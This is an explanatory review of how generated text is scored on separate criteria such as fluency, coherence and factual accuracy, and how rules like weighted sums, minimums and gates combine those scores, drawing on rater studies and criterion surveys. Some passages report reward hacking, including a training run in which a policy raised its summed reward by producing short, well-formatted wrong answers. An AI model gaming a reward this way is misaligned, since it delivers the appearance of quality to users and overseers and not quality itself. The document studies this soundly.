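# Splitting the quality of generated text into criteria and combining them into one score

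## What it means to split quality into criteria and combine them again

People who build or buy language models need to know how good the generated text is. Evaluators can ask a rater for one overall rating of a text or for a separate rating on each of several *criteria*, such as fluency (correct grammar and word choice), coherence (sentences that connect and follow a sensible order) or factual accuracy. The separate ratings make up the text's *profile*. Because a decision usually needs one number, evaluators then apply a rule that turns the profile into a single score or ranking. This step is called *aggregation*.

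Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (NLG is natural language generation), give an example of what splitting quality into criteria adds. A news story reports that West Berkshire Council is setting up an academy to train mental health staff and hopes to shorten waiting times. One candidate summary is fluent but falsely says the academy is for sale. Another correctly gives the council's target for waiting times but omits the academy. If a rater gave each summary 2 out of 5, a developer would not know which fault to fix in which summary. Separate scores for accuracy and for coverage of the main points would show this. The useful criteria vary by task, and researchers disagree about what several of their names mean.

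### Why one overall rating is often not enough

A rater who gives a text one overall score has already combined several criteria, but the score doesn't show how. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to infer the weights in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and a different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less. Some kinds of error, such as harmful content and bad grammar, had no estimated effect, but they occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the result is weak evidence of how raters treat them when they do occur.

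The same researchers then instructed models to write in a more or a less assertive tone. Judged against the researchers' own careful annotation of a subset, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68, though it is unclear which influences which. The models date from 2023 and the criteria's exact weights have probably changed since, but the weakness is in the raters at least as much as in the models.

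Answer length also influences overall votes. On public comparison sites, users see two answers and vote for the better one. *SciArena* (2025), which describes such a site for questions about scientific literature, estimated a coefficient of 0.141 for answer length, where a positive value means that longer answers win more often. It cites 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimated the effect of a length difference on human votes at 21.4% in win rate, and found no significant effect of a difference in content. The content finding depends on how the study modelled content, and a longer answer may also be more complete, so neither result proves that voters ignore substance, but both show that an overall vote is a poor way to find out whether they do.

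Asking for separate scores does not automatically solve this problem. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn of the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a text affects the scores for particular attributes. For example, readers take a smooth text to be true because it is easy to process. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 measured factual correctness and completeness with rating scales open to this error. They recommend breaking the text into single facts and checking those instead.

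### What the single number is for

The most visible use of combined scores is to rank systems. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) averages a model's accuracy on four tests of factuality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nearly tied on this average, with 62.1 and 61.8. But GPT-5 led by 77.7 to 63.9 on questions that require web search, and Gemini led by 63.2 to 55.8 on questions that a model must answer from memory. Someone choosing a model for a search assistant would do better to look at the separate scores than at the average.

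A second use is best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to one prompt, scores each and shows the user only the one with the highest score. The aggregation rule therefore determines which answer the user sees.

The third use is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers, and each answer receives a number called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward often comes from a *reward model*. In the procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The policy then trains on those scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards answers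 that exploit errors in the reward model. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which the reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

Rewards and rankings can also come from an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted or trained to score text. Researchers usually check a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that the judge and the people put the texts in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. For the share of essential facts that an answer covers, Cheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between their automatic judge and human annotators. The two clearly tend to agree, but they still differ on many individual answers. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the judge reproduces the human scores, including any tendency to penalize factual errors too lightly.

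### Four rules for combining scores

Suppose an answer has scores s₁ to sₙ on n criteria, each between 0 and 1, and that the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. The most common rule is the *weighted sum*:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A weighted mean with equal weights is the ordinary mean. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce writing, scores texts with a weighted mean and derives the weights for each task from human choices between pairs of texts.

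The *minimum* ignores everything except the worst score:

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores and takes the n-th root:

S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

To weight a geometric mean, one raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying, and drops the root. A single index can use different rules at different levels. The United Nations uses a geometric mean to combine health, education and income in its Human Development Index. Within education, though, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use an ordinary mean for two schooling measures, on the ground that a country may freely substitute one for the other.

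A *gate* makes one criterion a condition for credit on the rest. If criterion k is the required one and t is the threshold, a gate followed by a mean reads:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n if sₖ ≥ t, and S = 0 otherwise

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) applies a gate by disqualifying answers that fail to address the user's request, even if every statement in them is faithful to the source document. Otherwise a model could score well with safe, empty sentences. In training, the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines a helpfulness score with a safety score so that truly unsafe content earns zero reward, however helpful it is. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that multiplying by a score that is always 0 or 1 is the same as gating on it, while multiplying by a score with values in between gives a softer gate with no abrupt threshold.

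These rules differ in how much *compensation* they allow, meaning how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for statisticians who rank countries, gives an example in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Their sums are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If each country gains one point on its second indicator, the first country's geometric mean rises by 19% and the other's by only 4%, so this rule gives the first country a strong reason to improve its low scores.

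A weighted sum trades criteria off at a constant rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in fluency cancels a loss of 0.1 in accuracy, whether accuracy was high or low before. The OECD handbook therefore cautions that weights in a sum express trade-offs, although most people who set them believe they express importance. The geometric mean also allows compensation, but in proportion to the scores. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on financial document retrieval, explains that halving one score and doubling another leaves the result unchanged, while a score close to zero pulls the whole product down. The minimum allows no compensation. A gate allows none below its threshold, but if a mean follows, it allows full compensation above the threshold.

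### Three answers under four rules

Suppose we have three answers to the same question. Answer A is polished but largely wrong, B is accurate but plain and slightly clumsy, and C is accurate and well written but far too long.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Freedom from bias | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Coherence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
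| Conciseness | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mean | **0.84** | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.77 | **0.81** |
| Gate at 0.8 on accuracy, then mean | 0 | 0.78 | **0.83** |

A wins under the mean because its four high scores make up for its low accuracy score. B wins under the minimum, which counts only each answer's lowest score, because its lowest score is higher than the others'. C wins narrowly under the geometric mean, which penalizes A for its 0.4 more than C for its 0.5. The gate removes A before any averaging.

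None of the three answers beats another on every criterion. They all lie on what economists call the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. The scores alone therefore don't determine which answer is best.

The result depends on the numbers inside the rule as well as on the type of rule. If the weighted sum gives accuracy a weight w and divides the remainder equally among the other four criteria, A wins at w = 0.20 (equal weights), C wins once w passes about 0.22, and B wins above 0.60. The gate is just as sensitive, since raising its threshold from 0.8 to 0.88 would exclude C and leave only B. Whoever sets these numbers is judging what matters in the text. Hardly anyone would defend choosing A for a question about drug doses, but it might be the right choice for a birthday toast. All of this also assumes that 0.9 on fluency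 and 0.9 on accuracy are comparable, and adding them makes sense only under strict conditions.

### How much the rule matters in practice

The three answers were invented to make the rules disagree. With real texts, the disagreement can be modest. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support dialogue, applied four rules to the same 1,829 machine-written replies and selected the top quarter under each. With the mean, 11 of the 457 selected replies (2.4%) had a score in the lowest quarter for either their support strategy or their final response. With the geometric mean, the minimum, or a product that used those two scores as gates, none of the selected replies did. The test is partly circular, because it counts failures using the same scores that went into the rules, but it shows that compensation occurs in real data and gives an idea of how often.

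The rule for combining scores may hardly affect how whole systems rank. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, uses the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 would get 54, compared with 70 from the ordinary mean. But when *ATLAS* re-ranked 26 models with the ordinary and the geometric mean, the rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.995. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, made the same comparison with the minimum included and reports a correlation of at least 0.94. This is probably because models that do well in one category tend to do well in the others, so few have very uneven scores.

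Training is different, because the policy changes in response to its scores. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Under that sum, a correct answer that fails on format and length, with profile (1, 0, 0), earns as much as a wrong answer that passes only on format, (0, 1, 0). Format and length are easier to learn than correctness. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The same rule would have made little difference to a leaderboard, but in training it pushed the policy towards short, correctly formatted wrong answers.

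### Which evidence answers which question

Disputes about combined scores often mix several questions that need different kinds of study. Surveys of published evaluations can show which criteria researchers use and whether two papers use "coherence" in the same sense, but not whether anyone can measure it. That requires rating studies, in which several people score the same texts on the same criteria. Researchers can test LLM judges by comparing their scores with human ones, or by planting a known fault in a text and checking which scores change.

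Theorems can show which aggregation rules follow from which assumptions, but not whether real raters and texts satisfy those assumptions. Researchers can estimate the weights people actually apply by fitting a statistical model to their overall judgements. People might not endorse those weights, as the small penalty for factual errors in the data of Hosking and colleagues suggests. Only training experiments can isolate how a rule affects a policy optimised against it, though they often use models much smaller than the leading ones. Observing released models covers the systems people use, but developers change many things at once between versions, and outsiders can rarely trace a fault to the aggregation rule.

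## Surveys of published evaluations: which criteria are used and what they mean

The name of a criterion is a poor guide to what researchers measured. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 578 papers from the main conferences on natural language generation between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 that reported a human evaluation. These papers evaluated single criteria 478 times, under 204 different names. The team grouped the evaluations by what the raters had judged and found 71 distinct criteria, so about two thirds of the names were redundant.

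The opposite problem, using one name for several meanings, is more harmful because it makes results look comparable when they are not. "Fluency" had 15 meanings. Some researchers who used the word asked raters about grammar, others about readability or whether a person could have written the text, and several about two or three of these at once. "Readability" had 10 meanings and "coherence" had 8. When the team classified the 478 evaluations by what raters had actually judged, fluency accounted for only 17 and grammaticality for 39.

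Incomplete reporting explains part of the confusion. Papers did not define the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and did not give the question raters answered for 311. In 50 cases the question mentioned two or more criteria, such as fluency and grammaticality. Some scores reported as measuring a single criterion therefore combine several with unknown weights, as overall ratings do.

The figure of 71 is uncertain, and another team might well have arrived at a different one. In the second of two tests, nine annotators assigned evaluations to criteria with an agreement of 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among the five who agreed most with everyone else was 0.25. The team then revised its instructions again but did not repeat the test. Still, the low agreement supports the main finding, since specialists often couldn't tell from a paper what its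 raters had judged. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) describes a similar situation in dialogue research, with more than 27 criteria and few papers using exactly the same ones. One team there defined "fluent" as grammatically correct, and another defined "readability" the same way.

### A taxonomy of criteria

Four years later, Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024), in *QCET*, observed that researchers were still making up new names and definitions. They thought the list of 71 criteria was too unwieldy for everyday use, so they arranged the criteria in a browsable tree, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, added two surveys of 60 papers each from 2022 to 2024. Their version of the taxonomy has 114 criteria drawn from 933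 evaluations. A longer description later that year, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, lists 111.

An evaluation's place in the tree depends on what makes one system better than another in that evaluation. For example, one study had eight people book flights by talking to a computer, and another had 200 people search the web. In both, a system is better if its users finish sooner, so both measure the speed of task completion. When a criterion's name doesn't match the question raters were asked, Belz and colleagues classify it by the question. They put one study of "naturalness" under native-speaker likeness because its raters had to say whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. A sentence can pass that test and still be unnatural in context, as a question about an overdrawn bank account would be in the middle of a recipe.

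The first division in the tree depends on what the evaluator has to look at:

- Quality of the text in its own right. The rater needs only the text, as for fluency.
- Quality relative to the input. The rater also needs what the system received, such as the article it had to summarize.
- Quality relative to a target output. The evaluator compares the text with a model answer. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, work this way. (The 2024 version had no separate branch for these.)
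- Quality relative to the outside world. The evaluator needs something else, such as an encyclopedia, or users with a task to complete.

The four criteria of SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, fall into the first two groups. A rater can judge fluency and coherence from the summary alone, but also needs the article to judge consistency and relevance.

Criteria can also be divided by type of scale. Correctness criteria, such as spelling, count errors, so a full score means that the text has none. Goodness criteria, such as fluency, have no such ceiling, because a text without a single clumsy phrase might still flow better. A full score there means only that the rater chose the top of the scale. For feature criteria, such as formality or complexity, neither end of the scale is better in general. A weighted sum therefore combines scores whose maximums mean different things.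 It also counts a higher score as better on every criterion, which is wrong for a feature until someone sets a target for it.

The third division separates form from content. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a reporting template for researchers, has a field for each of the three properties.

The five criteria from the example of three answers fit this scheme unequally well:

| Common name | Nearest criteria in QCET | What the rater needs besides the text |
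|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Fluency | Nothing |
| Coherence | Coherence | Nothing |
| Conciseness | Nonredundancy, informativeness, output length, appropriateness | Sometimes nothing, often knowledge of the reader |
| Hallucination (lack of factual accuracy) | Consistency with input, absence of additions, relative factual accuracy, factual truth | The input, a reference source or evidence about the world |
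| Bias | None | Often many other outputs |

### Fluency and coherence

In QCET, fluency means how well a text flows, without anything that makes the reader stop. It differs from grammaticality, which is measured by counting errors, and from readability, which improves with common words and short sentences. For example, a series of very short sentences with the same structure is readable but not fluent.

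In QCET, a coherent text needs a sensible order and clear links between statements, but it must also form a whole. A text can be fluent and still incoherent if each sentence reads well but has little to do with the one before. It is less clear whether coherence also concerns form. Belz and colleagues described it in 2024 as a property of form and content together, but the longer 2025 list files it under content alone. If the people who write the definitions have changed their classification, raters with a one-sentence instruction will probably disagree about it too.

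### Conciseness depends on the reader

QCET has no criterion named conciseness, but the everyday word covers at least four criteria that it does have. Nonredundancy means that a text repeats nothing and explains nothing needlessly. Belz and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a sentence about people who close a door using the handle fixed to it. Informativeness covers both how much a text conveys for its length and whether that amount suits the purpose. Output length is a feature, since some tasks call for shorter texts and others for longer ones. Appropriateness depends on context. In one study, experts from the UK's national weather agency judged whether computer-written forecasts had a suitable length.

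A rater can spot repetition from the text alone, but has to know the intended reader to judge whether an explanation is needless. A definition of hypertension is padding for a cardiologist but may be essential for a patient, so a conciseness score is ambiguous unless the reader is specified. One evaluation of summaries for lay readers counted sufficient explanation of technical terms as a merit, while a benchmark that always rewards brevity would give lower scores for the same explanations.

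Adjusting the weight on conciseness in a weighted sum doesn't solve this, because some readers may prefer a more concise text and others a less concise one. One remedy is to score how close a text comes to a target length. Belz and colleagues give the example of a booking website that needs short accommodation descriptions, where the better system stays closer to a given length range. This makes clear which lengths count as better, but someone still has to know the readers well enough to choose the range.

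### Contradicting the source and being false about the world

"Hallucination" is not a criterion in QCET either. People use the word both for text that departs from its source and for text that is false, and these faults can occur separately. Suppose a newspaper article misprints the year a bridge opened as 1973 instead of 1937. A summary that gives 1973 is faithful to the article but false, while one that gives 1937 is true but contradicts the article. A third summary omits the date and adds that the bridge also carries a railway, which is true and doesn't contradict the article but isn't in it.

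QCET has a separate criterion for each of these comparisons. Consistency with input may require only that the text does not contradict its source. Absence of additions is stricter and applies when a text should express everything in the input and nothing else, as when a program turns a table of data into sentences. For relative factual accuracy, the evaluator compares the text with a chosen reference source and treats whatever that source states as fact. Factual truth is the most demanding because the evaluator has to find out what is true and may have to resolve conflicting evidence. In one study of factual truth, participants used open web search to check computer-written sports reports and found an average of 19 errors per report.

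Whether faithfulness to the source or factual correctness matters more depends on the use. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness said, including the false parts. A patient who asks about a drug needs the truth, and an answer faithful to an outdated leaflet would be harmful. A single "accuracy" score that combines the two criteria would make a faithful summary of a false document look mediocre to both readers.

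### Bias as a property of many outputs

Belz and colleagues leave bias out of QCET, their taxonomy of quality criteria, and suggest it could go in a separate taxonomy of social, legal and ethical criteria. But researchers do score bias. When Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) sorted the criteria from thousands of papers into QCET for *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, they had to add an entry for absence of bias and stereotypes. That entry covers 172 uses under 109 names, compared with 409 uses under 95 names for harmful content. The name counts treat "Bias" and "bias" as different names, so they overstate the variety in both entries.

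Yang and colleagues placed the new entry among errors of content that an evaluator can judge against the outside world. That works for a text that contains a slur or states a stereotype, but not for bias that shows only when texts are compared. For example, a model might write job references from identical notes, with only the candidate's name changed from a man's to a woman's. If the references for men mention ability more often and those for women mention helpfulness more often, the model is biased, even though each letter might pass as a fair description of its candidate.

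An evaluator could measure this as the difference between two averages:

D = (share of letters for men that mention ability) − (share of letters for women that mention ability)

D describes the model, so no individual letter has a value of D. Because a model's answers vary by chance, even one matched pair of letters provides little evidence about D. This kind of bias therefore doesn't belong in the profile of a single text. In the example of three answers, the scores for freedom from bias could refer only to bias visible in each answer. An evaluator who ranks whole systems can still include D or use it as a gate. But D can't be calculated in best-of-N selection, which compares several answers to one prompt, or for a reward that depends on one answer at a time.

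QCET already allows for such scores in principle, because its definition of an output includes a set of texts evaluated as a whole. Researchers measure diversity this way, for instance by checking how much a model's poems differ from one another.

### What researchers measured from 2020 to 2025

The study by Yang and colleagues is much larger than the earlier surveys, because language models did most of the reading. The team collected 14,171 papers from four conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight models read each paper and recorded whether it dealt with text generation and whether it used automatic metrics, LLM judges or human evaluation. They also extracted details such as the names of the criteria. The team took the majority answer to each question, and a fourth model checked the extracted details against the paper and corrected them. The team then kept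 the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks that produce open-ended text, such as summarization, translation and dialogue. It left out code and mathematics, where evaluators can test whether an answer works or is correct.

Researchers then annotated 110 papers by hand. The models' final answers matched these annotations for 95% of papers on the use of LLM judges, 90% on human evaluation, and only about 75% on the other two questions. Most errors came from papers that the models had wrongly counted as text generation, and the later selection of tasks removed many of these papers. The broad trends in the use of LLM judges and human raters are therefore fairly trustworthy.

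The share of the papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43% over the whole period, so LLM judges are now more common than human raters. The evidence that judges are replacing people is mixed. After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one, perhaps because researchers who evaluate thoroughly do both. But papers on question answering, which has grown quickly, were only about half as likely as others to use human raters.

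The two methods also tend to cover different criteria. The table shows how often each criterion appeared, with a dash where it was not among the ten most common for that method. The counts seem to come from the wider set of papers on text generation, before the selection of 30 tasks.

| Criterion | Human evaluation | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 806 | – |
| Relevance to input | 805 | 438 |
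| Factual truth | 778 | 465 |
| Correctness of outputs | 694 | 480 |
| Coherence | 630 | 279 |
| Overall quality | 499 | 223 |
| Consistency with input | 476 | 260 |
| Absence of omissions | 408 | 196 |
| Informativeness | 391 | – |
| Internal consistency | 333 | 187 |
| Absence of harmful content | – | 241 |
| Usefulness | – | 236 |

Fluency is at the top of the list of criteria for human raters but is missing from the list for judges. Dialogue researchers now use fluency as a criterion far less often than they did, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because recent models rarely write clumsily. Judges came into use at about the same time as those models, which probably explains part of the difference.

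These counts are less reliable than the trends, because the model that sorted the criteria into QCET was given only their names. Howcroft and colleagues had found that names are often misleading, and had relied on definitions and rater instructions where papers gave them. The model put "factual consistency" under factual truth and "faithfulness" under consistency with input. But summarization researchers commonly use "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source article, so the figures for these two criteria probably mix things that QCET separates. Two annotators gave a sample of 155 assignments average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. These marks show that the names were sorted sensibly, but they don't establish what the raters in the original evaluations judged.

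### Metrics without a stated criterion

About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and most did not state which aspect of quality a metric was supposed to measure. In 50 papers that Yang and colleagues annotated by hand, two annotators checked whether each of 183 uses of a metric had a stated criterion. Both found one in 21% of cases, and the more generous annotator found one in 36%. Only 6% of the papers gave a criterion for every metric.

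Researchers were least likely to state a criterion for the most popular metrics. They stated one for 12% of the uses of BLEU and 11% of those of ROUGE, another measure of word overlap with a reference text. The criteria stated for BLEU varied between papers and included coherence, relevance and how much content a text had kept. In QCET's terms, BLEU measures similarity to a target output, so a good paraphrase can be coherent and relevant and still score low because it uses different words. If an evaluator puts BLEU into a weighted sum with ratings for fluency and accuracy, it is unclear which criterion BLEU's weight applies to.

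### How often researchers check judges against people

Of the 3,334 papers, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37%) compared the judge's scores with human ones. The share was similar in 2025. Some of the remaining researchers may have relied on checks that others had published. But 179 papers used both LLM judges and human raters and reported no comparison. In 76% of these, the two had scored at least one criterion in common, so comparing their scores would have taken little extra work.

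In studies that compared judges with people, the two agreed moderately well on overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlations were near or below 0.4, and results varied widely between studies. These results come from only 70 papers, which people read by hand because the automatic extraction failed for these comparisons. The software that converted the papers to text lost most of the tables, where researchers usually report results for separate criteria. In a test on 90 papers, people found about 14 results per paper and the model found about 4. Overall quality made up 26% of the results the model extracted, but only 6% of those people found.

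Yang and colleagues conclude from low correlations that judges struggle with specific criteria. This is plausible, and the halo effect may well extend to judges, but low correlations can have other causes. If nearly all the texts are fluent, their order depends on small differences in rating, which are mostly noise. Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. And if "fluency" still has as many meanings as Howcroft and colleagues found, the judges and raters may have been scoring different things under the same name.

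## Human rating studies: how far people can score criteria separately

Scoring a text on several criteria is only worth the effort if the scores carry different information. If raters who give a text a high score for fluency nearly always give it a high score for accuracy too, the second score adds little, and a weighted sum counts much the same judgement twice. Rating studies have found strong correlations of this kind since the 1960s. Sometimes they arise because a good writer or system tends to do well on every criterion. They can also come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a text influences each score. Raters may then miss the texts that evaluators most need to find, such as fluent ones that are false.

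### Intelligibility and fidelity in 1966

ALPAC, a US National Academy of Sciences committee that assessed machine translation, reported an early experiment in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966). John Carroll of Harvard ran the experiment with three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, from which he selected 144 sentences. Eighteen students who knew no Russian rated the translated sentences for intelligibility from 1 to 9, without seeing the original. To measure fidelity, Carroll had the students read a careful translation of the same sentence and rate, from 0 to 9, how much it added to what they had already understood, so a high rating meant low fidelity. Eighteen readers of Russian did the same, but with the Russian original instead of the careful translation. No rater saw the same sentence in two translations.

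When ALPAC averaged the ratings for each translation, the two scales had an almost perfect inverse relationship. The more intelligible a translation was, the less information the original added. The report gives no correlation coefficient. But there were only six translations, in two well-separated groups. The human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 for intelligibility, and the machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. Almost any two sensible measures of quality would correlate strongly on such data.

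Carroll's measure of fidelity also contributed to the correlation, because someone who cannot make sense of a garbled sentence will learn a lot from the original, even if the garbled version contains all the right words. Several descriptions on the fidelity scale mention help with sentence structure.

A sentence's ratings for intelligibility and for how much the correct version added usually summed to about 10, but Carroll (1966), in a longer article with the same title, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, pointed out that single sentences often broke this pattern. One human translator wrote "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", where the Russian meant that by no means every machine may be called one. The students gave this sentence 8.33 for intelligibility and 5.67 for how much the correct version added, a total of 14. The readers of Russian,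 a separate group, gave it a total of 12, so the high total is unlikely to be due to chance. Other sentences had totals below 10. One machine-translated sentence got only 5.33 for intelligibility, but the students found that the correct version added nothing.

Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would usually be enough to compare translations. He still recommended collecting fidelity ratings too, in case some source of translations was particularly likely to misrepresent the original. This exception matters more now than in 1966, because language models usually write fluently even when they are wrong.

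According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), raters at WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, scored fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning a translation conveys) separately in 2006. From 2017 the official ratings concentrated on adequacy, partly because an earlier study had found that the two were highly correlated.

### SummEval: four criteria and two groups of raters

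Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, produced the ratings that many later studies rely on, including tests of language models as judges. They took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected summaries of each from 16 models published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts, who had all written about summarization, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

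- Coherence: the summary is well organised and builds from sentence to sentence into a whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: the individual sentences have no grammatical or formatting problems.
- Relevance: the summary includes only the important content of the article.

These definitions overlap a little. Raters had to penalize redundancy under relevance, but a summary that repeats itself is also likely to lose points for coherence, so these two scores should correlate somewhat even if raters followed the instructions perfectly.

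Agreement was modest at first, at 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts (1 would be perfect). The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing what the others had given, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of this gain came from correcting obvious slips, but the experts were no longer scoring independently, so three new experts working alone might well agree no better than these did in the first round. Even after the second round, the experts disagreed most on coherence and relevance, as they had before.

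The average scores of the crowd workers had almost no correlation with those of the experts. Fabbri and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace:

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear pronouns and factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
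| Factually correct, but repeats words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts gave the first summary a low score for consistency and the second a low score for fluency. The crowd workers gave each summary similar scores on all four criteria. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate this uniformity, but they also saw it in the crowd's ratings generally. They suggest that an impression of overall quality affected every score.

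A halo effect can't be the whole explanation. If the crowd workers had judged overall quality well and repeated that judgement for all four criteria, their scores would still have correlated with the experts' scores, but they didn't. The crowd workers did agree with one another slightly better than the experts did in their first round, so they seem to have shared an impression that had little to do with what the experts saw. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are measuring the intended criterion.

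The experts' scores do correlate across criteria, but unevenly. The averages that Fabbri and colleagues published for 17 systems (the 16 models and a baseline that copies the first three sentences) give these correlations:

| | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | | | 0.79 |

The correlation of 0.97 between consistency and fluency depends mostly on three weak systems that did badly on both, since the other 14 all scored above 4.6 for consistency. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts treated the two criteria as one. Copying is also a plausible cause, because many of these systems copy long passages from the article, and a sentence written by a professional journalist is usually grammatical as well as faithful to the article when copied.

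Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022) provide some support for this explanation in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*. They correlated the experts' scores for 1,700 SummEval summaries with simple properties of the text. The share of a summary's words that came from the article correlated at 0.34 with consistency and 0.24 with fluency, but only 0.07 with relevance and 0.01 with coherence. Summary length correlated at 0.21 with relevance and at less than 0.1 with the other three criteria. If all four scores had reflected one overall impression, each property would have correlated about equally with every criterion.

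Scores for individual systems also show that experts can separate criteria. Experts gave one model, which selected important sentences and rewrote them, an average of 4.67 for consistency but 2.38 for coherence. Their four scores therefore measure more than one distinct quality, though probably fewer than four, at least when whole systems are compared.

### How tone and first impressions affect error counts

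Raters could perhaps separate criteria more easily if they marked errors instead of choosing a number on a scale. Hosking and colleagues, using regression, found that overall ratings under-represent factual errors and misstatements of the request. They also checked how well crowdworkers detect these errors when asked about them directly. They told the crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately where possible. The table shows the share of texts in which the crowdworkers found factual errors and the share in which the researchers did, leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer.

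| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by error rate in the opposite order to the researchers. They found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers' accuracy scores would have judged the assertive style the most accurate. The researchers rated only about 60 texts per tone and were testing their own hypothesis, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% means little. But the 22-percentage-point gap between the two groups on assertive texts is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

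Tone also affected judgments of repetition. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive texts, while the crowdworkers found it in 1.2%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because raters can notice repetition just by reading the text.

In a second test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a prompt with two answers from the same model, one of which the model had written for a different prompt. The misplaced answers lost points for relevance, as they should. But crowdworkers also marked factual errors and self-contradiction more often in these answers, even though an accurate recipe is still accurate when it appears below a question about bicycles. They did not do the same for repetition, refusal or formatting.

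Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it, which would be a halo effect. The test is fairly good evidence for one because the misplaced answers came from the same models as the others. But some raters may have misunderstood "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", although the instructions told them to ignore the request when judging facts.

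### Scoring translations by marking errors

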